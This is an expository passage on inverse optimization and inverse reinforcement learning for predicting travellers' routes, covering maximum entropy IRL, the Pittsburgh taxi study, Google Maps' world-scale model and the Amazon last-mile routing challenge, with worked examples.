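In one experiment, the features came from the colours in a satellite image, and the planner learned from a single example path. In another part of the map, it kept to roads if the example had followed a road, and to trees if the example had gone among trees. For comparison, Ratliff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move directly. In a second experiment, which used laser data collected from a helicopter, the classifier typically got 70% to 85% of individual moves right, but its complete paths matched the teacher's poorly. A planner does better because it chooses all the moves together to reach the goal.

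The method can fail when demonstrations conflict. Suppose drivers split evenly between two routes, *x* and *y*. Each trip along *x* adds a constraint that *x* must cost less than *y* by a margin L, and each trip along *y* adds the reverse constraint. The slack for one trip of each kind adds up to at least 2L for any weights. All-zero weights achieve this minimum, so the method returns them and learns nothing about the roads.

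If drivers split 60–40 between two routes, then with a linear penalty on slack and only a slight penalty on the weights, the best solution makes the majority's route cost exactly L less than the other. A 99–1 split gives the same answer, so the estimated costs don't show how strongly drivers prefer the route. A squared penalty makes the gap depend on the split, but the model still doesn't give a probability for either route.

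Ziebart and colleagues expected such conflicts to be common, because drivers are imperfect and the features leave out things drivers respond to. Ratliff and colleagues could reply that they wanted only to imitate the teacher's output and made no claim about a true reward. That aim is reasonable for a robot with one consistent teacher, but less so for predicting a fleet of taxis.

### Deriving the maximum entropy model

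The maximum entropy method keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that a distribution over routes match the observed feature counts. Among the distributions that do, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, −Σ P(x) log P(x), measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the routes *x*. They argue that any other choice would favour some routes for reasons that do not come from the features.

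The formula follows from a short calculation with Lagrange multipliers, which are extra unknowns that enforce constraints. There is one multiplier θₖ for each feature and one, μ, to make the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(x) to zero gives

−log P(x) − 1 − μ − θ·f(x) = 0,

and therefore

P(x) = exp(−θ·f(x)) / Z = exp(−cost of x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes. The multipliers turn out to be the cost weights. Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a route's probability by *e*, about 2.72.

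| Route | Prior cost | exp(−cost) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–t | 6 | 0.00248 | 0.155 |
| s–b–t | 5 | 0.00674 | 0.422 |
| s–t | 5 | 0.00674 | 0.422 |

The traveller who takes s–a–t no longer contradicts the prior costs. The model expects to see that route on about one trip in six.

Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood, that is, choosing those that make the observed routes most probable, gives the same answer as maximizing entropy. If the weights apply to rewards, which are negative costs, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

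observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

The algorithm raises the cost of features that appear more often in the model's routes than in the drivers', lowers the cost of those that appear less often, and stops when the counts match. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at an inferior solution.

With a starting weight of 1 per kilometre, the model predicts an average of 5.155 km for the traveller who averages 5.2 km. The traveller drives slightly farther than predicted, so the weight has to fall, and it settles at log 2, or about 0.69. The routes then have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The model divides the 80% that feature matching left undecided equally between the last two routes because they have the same length.

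The scale of the costs now affects the predictions, though adding the same amount to every route's cost still does not. Doubling the prior costs lowers the probability of s–a–t from 0.155 to 0.063, and setting them all to zero makes each route equally likely, which fits only a traveller who chooses at random. The estimated scale therefore measures how consistently people take low-cost routes, but does not convert costs into minutes.

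### Counting every route in two passes

Both Z and the expected feature counts are sums over all routes, which Ziebart and colleagues compute with two passes over the network. The backward pass starts at the destination with B(t) = 1 and works back:

B(i) = Σ exp(−c(i–j)) · B(j), over the edges that leave *i*.

B(i) is the total weight, exp(−cost), of all routes from *i* to the destination, so B(s) equals Z. The forward pass does the same from the start, with F(s) = 1, and F(i) is the total weight of all routes from the start to *i*. The expected number of times that a traveller uses the edge from *i* to *j* is

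F(i) · exp(−c(i–j)) · B(j) / Z.

| Node | Backward total B | Forward total F |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.0160 | 1 |
| a | 0.0183 | 0.1353 |
| b | 0.0498 | 0.1353 |
| t | 1 | 0.0160 |

For the edge b–t, this gives 0.1353 × 0.0498 × 1 / 0.0160, which is 0.422 when computed from the unrounded values, the same as the probability of s–b–t. Multiplying each edge's expected use by its features and summing over all edges gives the expected feature counts.

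The backward pass is a softened version of the usual shortest-path calculation. If the value of node i is −log B(i), the pass computes it with a "soft minimum" over onward edges instead of the ordinary minimum. The soft minimum counts every onward route but gives low-cost routes the most weight. At *s* the value is 4.14, below the true minimum of 5, because several good routes lower the soft minimum.

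Loops can make the total infinite. If every junction has three onward roads, the number of paths triples with each edge. The cost per edge must then exceed roughly log 3, or 1.1, for the weights to shrink faster than the paths multiply. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps, which excludes endless loops. For Pittsburgh, the researchers also trained the model on a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which was faster and limited the effect of loops. Later work extended such methods to a worldwide road network.

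The 2008 paper gives only an approximation for actions with random outcomes, which don't arise on a road map. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, presents an exact treatment. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, as the most popular formulation of IRL.

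### Why junction-by-junction probabilities differ

An older method adds randomness at each junction separately. The probability of choosing an onward road is proportional to exp(−Q), where Q is the cost of the best route to the destination that begins with that road. In the five-edge network, the method gives the same answer as maximum entropy because the only choice is at *s*.

The two models differ when routes split more than once. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two separate later. The junction model divides the probability evenly at each fork, so the first route gets 50% and the others 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. On the return trip from B to A, the junction model's probabilities change, although the routes are the same.

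Researchers who label sequences of data call this effect label bias. It can make the lowest-cost route less probable than a higher-cost one that passes fewer forks. Fitting the junction model is also a non-convex problem, so an algorithm may stop at a solution that is only locally best. The maximum entropy model can also be written as a set of probabilities at junctions, but it calculates the value of continuing from all onward routes, while the junction model counts only the best one.

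### The Pittsburgh data

For 12 weeks, 25 Yellow Cab drivers carried GPS devices that recorded a position every 6 to 10 seconds while the cab moved. Their experience ranged from one month to 40 years, with a median of nine years. They covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers fitted the readings to the road map with a particle filter, a program that simulates many vehicles and concentrates on those that best match the data. They then split the records wherever a cab stayed slow for long enough, which produced about 13,000 trips.

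Splitting the data into trips was error-prone. A brief stop to let out a passenger can look like a wait at a traffic light, and two direct trips joined together can look like one odd detour. The team discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. It trained the models on 20% of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips (80%).

The map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. Each segment was a state, and moving onto the next segment was an action, so the model could attach costs to turns. Each route had 22 features. These were its mileage in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and its number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. The feature weights didn't depend on the destination, so trips to different places could all help estimate them.

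For each test trip, the models received the start and the destination and predicted the route.

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Junction model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Junction model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
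| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was significantly better than the others on every measure. Its lead of 1.06 in log probability, in the last column, means that it gave a typical observed path almost three times as much probability as the junction model did. Its lead in predicting a single best route was modest. The junction model's learned costs already gave more than four fifths of the improvement over travel time, so most of the gain came from learning costs rather than from using maximum entropy. The travel-time baseline was also crude, since it based each road's speed on the road's category and not on actual traffic.

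Ziebart and colleagues expressed the learned costs of turns and road types in seconds by assuming that a mile of interstate is driven at 65 miles per hour, which takes about 55 seconds. They also estimated a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per segment, which penalizes routes with many short roads. A route with 100 segments therefore has 140 seconds added to the costs of its miles and turns. The seconds measure overall dislike rather than travel time alone, because the researchers assumed that drivers trade off time against safety, stress, fuel and other factors. The weight on left turns, for example, combines delay and annoyance in a single number, so the two can't be separated.

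The companion study added traffic reports, the time of day, the day of the week and a separate adjustment for each road segment. The average distance matched rose to 82.6%, and the share of trips at least 90% matched rose to 61.0%. Some of that improvement may come from training on 80% of the routes instead of 20%. The effect of context is clearer in a test on 55,725 decisions at junctions, where adding context raised the share of correct predictions from 91.0% to 93.2%.

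A simpler model in the same study used only how often drivers had made each turn. It predicted 85.8% of turns correctly but matched only 62.4% of route distance, compared with 72.5% for the travel-time baseline. As with the robot paths, a model could get most single moves right and still predict whole routes badly.

The route probabilities can also be used to predict where a driver is going. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination is proportional to its prior probability times the total weight of routes to it from the driver's current position, divided by the total weight of routes to it from the start. For example, a cab that has been heading west is unlikely to be going to the east side of town. After 10% of a trip, the model's average error was 6.70 km, compared with 7.74 km for the best version of Predestination, a system that assumes people take efficient routes. The two were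 about equally accurate in the middle of the trip, and the new model was somewhat better near the end.

### The same model in transport economics

Transport researchers reached the same probabilities independently, from economic theories of choice. *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) presents the recursive logit model, in which a traveller at a junction sees the cost of each onward road plus a random term. The random term stands for anything the traveller knows and the analyst does not, such as a lorry blocking a lane. The traveller picks the road with the lowest total of its cost, its random term and the expected cost of the remaining journey.

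If the random terms are independent and follow the extreme value type I distribution, the choice of road at each junction has logit probabilities, in which the odds depend exponentially on differences in cost. Multiplying these probabilities along a route gives the route's probability, exp(−cost)/Z. Fosgerau and colleagues showed that choosing road by road in this way is equivalent to making one logit choice among infinitely many complete routes.

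Zimmermann and Frejinger describe the model of Ziebart and colleagues as equivalent to recursive logit, except in how researchers estimate it. The backward equations are linear in the unknown totals B(i), so transport researchers solve them exactly, as a linear system. Ziebart and colleagues approximate the solution by repeating the backward step a fixed number of times.

In the maximum entropy derivation, the probabilities describe what the analyst can justify predicting from the features, and the driver may simply be imperfect. In the recursive logit derivation, the driver always makes the best choice given circumstances the analyst cannot see. Because both derivations give the same formula, route data cannot show whether the 15.5% of trips along s–a–t were mistakes or sensible responses to a blocked road. This matters for a navigation service, which should correct mistakes but preserve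 good responses to hidden conditions.

Both derivations also handle overlapping routes badly. Suppose the map in the five-edge network shows b–t as two parallel carriageways, each with a cost of 3. The formula counts two routes through *b*, and their combined probability rises from 0.422 to 0.594, although nothing about the journey has changed. This happens because the random terms are assumed to be independent, but a driver who dislikes one carriageway for some hidden reason probably dislikes the other too. Overlap also weakens the case against the junction model in the three-route example. If the last two routes share most of their length, a split of 50%, 25% and 25% may be closer to the truth than three equal shares.

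Fosgerau and colleagues proposed an extra attribute, called link size, to correct for overlap between routes. Later models let the random terms of different routes be correlated, but they take much longer to fit. Zimmermann and Frejinger report that, for cyclists' routes on a network of 42,384 links, the basic model took one hour to fit and a nested version with only one more parameter took 336 hours.

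### One set of weights for 25 drivers

The Pittsburgh model used one set of weights for all drivers, although Ziebart and colleagues had evidence that people's preferences differ. They showed 21 college students maps of familiar trips and asked which route they would take in six situations, such as the morning rush hour or just after snow. On the best-known trip, no more than eight students chose any one of the seven routes in any situation. Only six students chose the same route in all six situations. Four commercial mapping services recommended three different routes for that trip. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that only 35% of 2,517 routes driven by 102 people were the fastest according to a commercial route planner.

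A model with shared weights treats differences between drivers' preferences as noise. Suppose one driver always takes s–a–t, another always takes the direct road, and both make the same number of trips. The model that best fits their combined records gives the two routes equal costs and equal probabilities, even though each driver has a strong preference. It would predict either driver's next trip no better than a coin toss, while someone who knew which driver it was could predict it with certainty.

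The 21 students rated how much they liked exploring an unfamiliar area, from 1 for strong dislike to 5 for strong liking. Their average was 2.95, close to the 3 that meant "don't care". That average misrepresents most of them, since only four chose 3, while nine disliked exploring and eight liked it.

The method allows separate weights for each driver, as Ziebart and colleagues note. The Pittsburgh data contained about 370 usable trips per driver, which might have been enough to estimate 22 weights. But each driver's estimates would have used about a twenty-fifth of the data, and a driver with no recorded trips would have had no weights.

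## Google Maps: learning travel preferences on a worldwide road network

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) extended the Pittsburgh approach from one city to the world's roads. The Google team used a graph with 200 million states and trained on 110 million trips. That was enough data to fit separate costs for each region and even each edge, though the team didn't fit separate weights for each traveller.

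### Learning rewards instead of a policy

A navigation app could learn a policy, which gives the next turn directly, instead of costs, but the right turn depends on the destination. In the five-edge network, a traveller at *s* should turn towards *a* if the trip ends at *a*, but not if it ends at *b*. A table of turns therefore needs an entry for every combination of edge and destination, while a table of costs needs only one per edge. Google's graph has about 360 million edges and 200 million possible destinations, so the table of turns would have about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries. A neural network could replace the table, but the app would have to run it at every step of every requested route, which the team considered impractical.

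*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that Google computes the cost of every edge once, in advance, on servers that have no access to individual trips, and keeps the results in memory. When a user enters a destination, a fast graph search finds the lowest-cost path. A new destination changes only where the search ends. The lowest-cost path is also the most probable one under the maximum entropy model, so the app doesn't need to compute probabilities.

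This assumes that the same costs apply whatever the destination. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of the field, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) cite a study of Shanghai taxis in which learned rewards predicted routes to destinations left out of training. They caution that this result doesn't prove the rewards would hold in another city or under a different transport policy.

In an earlier Google design, proposed in *Naturalistic Routing Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hartert, Barnes and Abueg, 2021), a routing engine would generate several routes for each trip. The system would adjust the costs to favour the route closest to the user's track, generate new routes with those costs and repeat. The new routes matter because a fixed list limits what the system can learn. If no route on the list has a toll, for example, the system can't learn whether drivers avoid tolls. The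 appendix to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* rejects simply reranking the five or so routes that Google's route service returns, because the route the user took was often not among them.

### Making the computation fit

Inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a routing problem at every training step, and the worldwide graph is too large for a processor's fast memory, so the team divided the graph into regions and trained a separate model on the trips in each. A region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider every reasonable route between a trip's start and destination. Separate models also allow for local preferences. When the team tried one region's model in another, accuracy fell.

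The team then compressed the graph. The processors store it as a table that gives every node the same number of slots for outgoing edges, so a few junctions with many exits leave unused slots at most other nodes. The team split those junctions into several nodes with fewer exits. It also merged each node that has only one exit into the next node and added up their features. Merging is exact if the cost is a weighted sum of features, but only approximate if a neural network computes it. In a test, the two steps made training 2.7 times faster and barely changed accuracy, from 0.454 to 0.455.

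A better starting point also sped up the backward pass, which computes B(i), the total weight of all routes from node *i* to the destination. The original maximum entropy method starts with 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else, so information spreads by only one edge per round. The new version, MaxEnt++, first runs Dijkstra's algorithm and gives each node the weight of its lowest-cost route. In the five-edge network with the prior costs, B(a) and B(b) then start at their final values, and B(s) starts at exp(−5), or 0.0067. One round raises B(s) to its final value of 0.0160, while the original method needs two. On Google's data, the new starting point made training 16% faster without reducing accuracy.

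Training could still fail when costs came close to zero, because routes with loops then outweigh all the others. The appendix gives a test for this that uses a matrix of exp(−cost) for each edge, with one row and one column for every node except the destination. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the total weight of routes grows with each extra edge, so the totals are finite if it is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1.

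### Receding horizon inverse planning

The team's new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, avoids this failure by considering all onward routes only for the next *H* moves. Beyond that horizon it assumes that the traveller takes the cheapest path. For each observed trip, it works as follows:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the lowest cost from every node to the destination.
2. Update these values *H* times with the soft minimum from the maximum entropy model. This gives a random policy, with a probability for each move.
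3. At every node on the observed route, work out which edges the traveller would be expected to use in two continuations. One begins with the traveller's actual next move and the other with a move drawn from the policy. Both then follow the random policy up to the horizon and the cheapest path after it.
4. Lower the costs of edges that are more common in the first continuation, and raise the costs of edges that are more common in the second.

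Three settings of *H* reproduce older methods. These methods differ on the Pittsburgh example, where one of three equally good routes splits off at the first fork and the other two separate later.

| Horizon *H* | Equivalent method | Prediction for the three routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum margin planning | One route, with the tie broken arbitrarily |
| 1 | Bayesian IRL | 50%, 25% and 25% |
| Infinite | Maximum entropy IRL | One third each |

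With *H* = 0, the algorithm always compares the observed route with a single lowest-cost alternative. It becomes maximum margin planning once the costs include the required margin. The form of Bayesian IRL used here is the junction model from Pittsburgh.

Values in between account for forks fewer than *H* edges ahead. If the second fork is one edge after the first, *H* = 2 already gives each route a third. If the second fork is 15 edges away, *H* = 10 still gives 50%, 25% and 25%. In Google's tests, training with a horizon of 10 produced the most accurate routes and was 70% faster than with the maximum entropy method.

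### How often the routes matched

The team split two weeks of trips evenly by date into training and test data. It discarded trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long. The remaining trips averaged 9.7 km and about 100 road segments.

The edge features included distance, surface, speed limit, road type and a travel time predicted from past traffic. The team compared three models: a weighted sum of the features (3,900 parameters worldwide), a small neural network (144,000) and a model with a separate adjustment for each edge (360 million). All three started from existing costs, which were predicted travel times plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

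Training the final global model took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over many graphics processors. The team therefore compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. Accuracy in the table is the share of test trips for which a method's optimal path exactly matches the user's route. Overlap is the number of edges in both routes divided by the number in at least one of them. The learned models combine the neural network with per-edge adjustments.

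| Area | Costs | Driving accuracy | Driving overlap | Two-wheeler accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine metropolitan areas | Travel time | 0.4034 | 0.6566 | 0.4506 |
| | Travel time plus penalties | 0.4274 | 0.6823 | 0.4475 |
| | Maximum margin | 0.4682 | 0.6781 | 0.5220 |
| | Bayesian IRL | 0.4988 | 0.7063 | 0.5546 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.5007 | 0.7062 | 0.5490 |
| | Receding horizon | 0.5030 | 0.7086 | 0.5564 |
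| World | Travel time | 0.3891 | 0.6538 | – |
| | Travel time plus penalties | 0.4283 | 0.6907 | – |
| | Receding horizon | 0.4958 | 0.7208 | – |

Google's headline improvement of 16–24% is relative to the accuracy of the hand-tuned costs. For driving worldwide, accuracy rose by 6.75 percentage points, or about one more exact match for every 15 trips. The 24% is for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, and comes from the nine metropolitan areas because Google had no worldwide data for these vehicles. Gains by city ranged from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto.

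About half of all drives still didn't match exactly. Exact matching is a strict test, since a model that independently got each segment right 99.3% of the time would match only about half of 100-segment trips. But many of the misses were large. Exact matches have an overlap of 1, so an average overlap of 0.7208 means the other trips averaged about 0.45. Two routes of equal length with that overlap share only about 62% of their segments.

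A single set of costs probably can't close this gap, because drivers differ. Researchers writing in Discover followed hundreds of drivers in four European cities for several months and found that roughly half of the drivers' favourite routes weren't the ones navigation devices suggest.

The choice among the best IRL methods made little difference to accuracy. Receding horizon planning beat the next-best method by 0.23 percentage points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers. Neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.051 and 0.122), although the team considered its tests conservative. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a horizon of 10 works well because people compare all the routes nearby and plan only roughly further ahead. The differences in accuracy are too small to be strong evidence of how people plan, and speed is a better reason to use the method.

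The cost model mattered more. With receding horizon planning, driving accuracy in the nine areas was 0.4552 for the weighted sum, 0.4626 for the neural network, 0.4926 for the per-edge adjustments and 0.5030 for the last two combined. However, the per-edge model estimated probabilities poorly, giving observed drives an average log probability of −26.7, compared with −3.9 for the weighted sum. This would be a problem for a planner forecasting how traffic divides between routes, though it hardly affects an app that needs only the best route.

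### What the per-edge adjustments learned

The per-edge model resembles the older method of changing prior costs as little as possible, measured by absolute distance. Each adjustment starts at zero, and training penalizes the sum of the adjustments' absolute sizes, so most edges should stay near their prior costs unless changing them fits the observed trips better. Unlike the older method, the model doesn't require every observed route to become optimal.

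The team looked at the places with the largest adjustments and found errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a large gate. Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour, but many drove through the gate, which was almost never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment. The team capped every edge's total reward at zero, so the adjustment could cancel the mistaken penalty but couldn't make the total reward positive. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned a large penalty for it.

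These adjustments improve routes, but they aren't preferences. If the Nottingham adjustment were a preference, it would mean that drivers enjoy passing a gate. The edge costs combine travellers' preferences with corrections for errors in Google's road data, and the trips alone don't separate the two. The team acknowledges that even after careful data cleaning, its model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

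It also lists personalization as a possible next step, which others have since pursued. Mehta (2026), in *Waze's latest update is all about Gemini*, reports that Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, is making its route recommendations more personal. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) tries to reproduce individual drivers' routes.

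### Trips that the app helped to choose

The training trips came from people navigating with Google Maps. Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone* confirms that the company collects such data during turn-by-turn navigation. These users saw a suggested route, and some presumably followed it without considering any other. Tran and colleagues therefore warn that routes selected by a platform may not reveal the population's preferences.

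The five-edge network shows how large the bias could be. Suppose travellers have no preference between the direct road and the route through *b*, but the app always suggests the direct road. If 95% follow the suggestion and the rest go through *b*, the maximum entropy model estimates that the direct road's cost is lower by log 19, or about 2.9 units. If the app had suggested *b*, the same travellers' choices would have led to the opposite estimate. Learning from these trips would therefore reinforce the app's earlier suggestions.

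The assumed 95% comes from *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study by engineers at Alibaba, whose map app Amap is among the largest in China. They write that over 95% of users follow the top-ranked route, but in their live test users deviated from it on 35% to 39% of trips. Both figures could be right if most people set off on the suggested route and many leave it later.

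For Google, the bias affects the test as well as the training, because a model that imitates the app's earlier suggestions will match more of the test trips. Imitation can't explain everything, since the drivers in Nottingham ignored the detour the app gave them. But the hand-tuned costs in the table use past traffic, so the app's live suggestions may have differed, and a trip that didn't match those costs may still have followed the app. Trips on which users rejected the suggested route would be better evidence of their preferences, but the study doesn't report results for them separately. Barnes mentions improvements for users in live experiments but gives no figures.

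Zhao and colleagues try to avoid the problem by defining each preference in advance instead of inferring it. For their "fastest" option, the goal is the lowest predicted travel time, with distance at most 5% above the existing system's and no increase in traffic lights or alleyways. Their method learns several sets of edge costs whose lowest-cost routes serve this goal. It still uses recorded trips to predict travel times, but travel times depend much less on what the app recommended.

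In an offline test on trips from Beijing and Shanghai, the learned costs reduced the average predicted time of 1,280 seconds by 64.5 seconds, while reranking the routes that the system already produced reduced it by only 37.9 seconds. The learned costs aren't estimates of what drivers care about, because the engineers decided what counts as a good route. Their "regular" option also brings back some of the bias, because it is designed to minimize how often users leave the suggested route, which depends on how people respond to the app.

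## Delivery tours: learning the costs behind travelling-salesman solutions

The drivers in Pittsburgh and on Google Maps were going from one place to another, and shortest-path solvers handle those trips quickly. A delivery driver has to visit a list of addresses and return to the depot, so the forward problem becomes the travelling-salesman problem. The inverse problem also gets harder, even with a single observed tour and a perfect map.

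### Explaining a single tour

An analyst can check that a path is optimal by computing the lowest cost of reaching the target from every node and then verifying one condition per edge. No equally quick check is known that works for every tour. Finding one cheaper tour proves that a tour isn't optimal, but proving that it is optimal requires showing that no other tour costs less.

The inverse problem is at least as hard as this check. A fast method for finding the smallest change to the prior costs that makes a given tour optimal would also be a fast check, because that change is zero exactly when the tour is already optimal. Ahuja and Orlin proved that easy forward problems have easy inverses, but their theorem doesn't cover hard forward problems.

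In practice, good solvers find optimal tours for many networks of moderate size. Cutting-plane methods use such a solver to attack the inverse problem:

1. Run the solver with the prior costs.
2. If the observed tour costs no more than the solver's tour, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the requirement that the observed tour must cost no more than the solver's tour.
4. Find the costs closest to the prior ones that satisfy every requirement collected so far. Run the solver with these costs and return to step 2.

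Each new inequality cuts away part of the space of cost vectors, which explains the name. The island algorithm for paths works in much the same way.

Adding a sixth road to the five-edge network, from *a* to *b* with a cost of 2, and making every road two-way gives a small example with three tours. Suppose the driver takes s–b–a–t–s, the tour with the highest total cost.

| Tour | Prior costs | s–t lowered from 5 to 3 | b–t raised from 3 to 5 |
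|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–t–b–s | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| s–a–b–t–s | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| s–b–a–t–s (observed) | 13 | 11 | 13 |

The solver first returns s–a–t–b–s, which costs 2 less than the observed tour. If the analyst measures change by absolute distance, lowering s–t from 5 to 3 is one of the smallest changes that close this gap. But it also lowers the cost of s–a–b–t–s, which the solver returns in the second round. Raising b–t from 3 to 5 instead satisfies both inequalities with the same total change, and the observed tour then ties for cheapest.

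The method always finishes because a network has finitely many tours, but it may need many rounds, each of which involves solving a travelling-salesman problem. It also requires every observed tour to be exactly optimal under the same costs, which is unlikely with real drivers.

In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023), Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues compared a cutting-plane algorithm from 2009 with their own learning algorithm. They simulated deliveries to 200 customers by up to 15 vehicles, with delivery windows that changed between instances. The true costs were driving times on real roads. Both algorithms started from straight-line distances and learned from 50 optimal solutions. The learning algorithm was clearly better at both recovering the true costs and predicting new routes.

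They also mention research on a different version of the inverse problem, where the goal is to find the smallest change to the edge costs that makes a particular algorithm return the observed tour. The algorithm could be an exact solver or a rule of thumb. The nearest-neighbour rule always goes to the closest unvisited place. The 2-opt method starts with any tour and keeps replacing two of its edges with a lower-cost pair until no such swap is left.

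These two rules make the inverse problem far easier. With twenty nodes, a tour has roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ alternatives, but only 170 of them differ from it by a single 2-opt swap. The nearest-neighbour rule requires 171 comparisons between edges if the start is known. These conditions are all linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the smallest total change to the costs that satisfies them, as long as the costs can be any nonnegative numbers.

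The inferred costs also depend on the algorithm the driver is assumed to use. In the example, a driver who follows the nearest-neighbour rule from *s*, and breaks the tie between *a* and *b* in favour of *b*, will drive s–b–a–t–s. The prior costs then explain the observed tour unchanged, although that tour is the most expensive of the three. An analyst who assumes the driver plans perfectly would conclude that the prior costs are wrong by a total of at least 2.

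### The Amazon routing challenge

In 2021, Amazon and MIT ran the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, in which entrants tried to predict the order in which experienced drivers make their deliveries. It had 2,285 participants. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, describe the data and their own entry, which won the top prize of $100,000.

The training data consisted of 6,112 routes from 17 depots in and around Austin, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and Seattle. The routes had between 32 and 237 stops, with an average of 148. For each route, entrants received the estimated travel time between every pair of stops, the delivery windows, the package sizes and the order in which the driver made the stops. Each stop also had a zone ID, a code such as A-2.1E for a small planning area. The organizers kept another 3,072 routes hidden for the final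 test.

Drivers' tours were slower on average than the fastest possible ones. Cook and colleagues selected 1,107 training routes that Amazon had rated as high quality and that had no failed deliveries. An exact solver found tours with an average travel time of 10,853 seconds, while the drivers' tours averaged 12,250 seconds, about 23 minutes (12.9%) longer. Amazon's explanation was that drivers know things that are missing from its software, such as which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together.

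Delivery windows don't seem to explain much of the difference. The drivers missed 647 windows on these routes, almost as many as the 667 to 695 missed by tours computed without considering the windows.

van Beek (2022), in *Learning Drivers’ Preferences in Delivery Route Planning*, gives the formula that scored each predicted tour against the driver's:

score = SD × ERPₙₒᵣₘ / ERPₑ

SD, the sequence deviation, measures how much the two orders of stops differ. The other terms come from an edit distance, which compares two lists by the edits needed to turn one into the other. ERPₑ is the number of edits, and ERPₙₒᵣₘ is their total size in normalized travel time. The fraction is therefore the average size of an edit, so confusing two neighbouring houses raises the score much less than confusing two distant ones. A perfect prediction scores 0, and an entry's final score was its average over the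 hidden routes.

On the 1,107 selected routes, random tours scored about 0.92 and the fastest tours 0.0703. Travel time alone therefore predicts much of what drivers do. The three prize-winning entries scored 0.0248, 0.0353 and 0.0391 on the hidden routes.

### Learning costs between zones

Few addresses appear in more than one route, so the data contain almost no repeated evidence about the cost of going from one stop to another, but zones do recur. A typical route covers about 20 zones with seven stops in each, and drivers usually finish one zone before they start the next.

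The order of the zones also accounts for most of the score. When Cook and colleagues gave their program the driver's own zone order and let it choose the order of stops within each zone, the score fell to about 0.005. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues therefore learned the costs of going from zone to zone, separately for each depot:

1. Reduce each driver's tour to a sequence of zones.
2. Learn costs between zones that explain these sequences.
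3. For a new list of stops, use the learned costs to find the cheapest tour of the zones.
4. Find the fastest order of stops that follows this sequence of zones.

Working with zones also makes the computation manageable, because a route at the largest depot covers only 23 zones on average. Cook and colleagues' exact solver took an average of 142 seconds for each full tour. At that speed, a single pass through the 6,112 training routes would take about ten days.

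In the final model, the cost of going from zone *i* to zone *j* has two parts:

cᵢⱼ = θᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ

The algorithm learns θᵢⱼ, which starts as the straight-line distance between the centres of the two zones. Mᵢⱼ is a fixed penalty that the researchers chose after studying the zone IDs. In the zone A-2.1E, the region is "A-2", and the area is the region plus the final letter, E. Drivers tend to finish one area before starting another, and likewise for regions. Zones visited consecutively also tend to have similar IDs, which most often differ by a single step in one letter or number.

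The penalty is 1 for leaving an area, 1 for leaving a region, and 1 for each step by which the two IDs differ. Going from A-2.1E to A-2.2E has a penalty of 1, while going from A-2.3B to A-3.1A has a penalty of 6. The starting distances are in degrees of latitude and longitude and are much smaller than 1, so at first they matter mainly when two sequences have the same total penalty.

### The augmented suboptimality loss

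Learning needs a measure of how badly the current costs explain a driver's tour. The ordinary suboptimality loss is the extra cost of the observed tour over the cheapest one, and all-zero costs reduce it to zero. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, added a distance term and called the result the augmented suboptimality loss:

loss = maximum over *x* in *X* of [c·x̂ − c·x + d(x̂, x)]

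Here x̂ is the observed route. In the version for routes, d(x̂, x) is the number of edges in exactly one of the two routes. The calculation below is for the original path problem on the five-edge network, with the prior costs and s–a–t as the observed route.

| Route | Cost | Differing edges | 6 − cost + differing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–t (observed) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| s–b–t | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| s–t | 5 | 3 | 4 |

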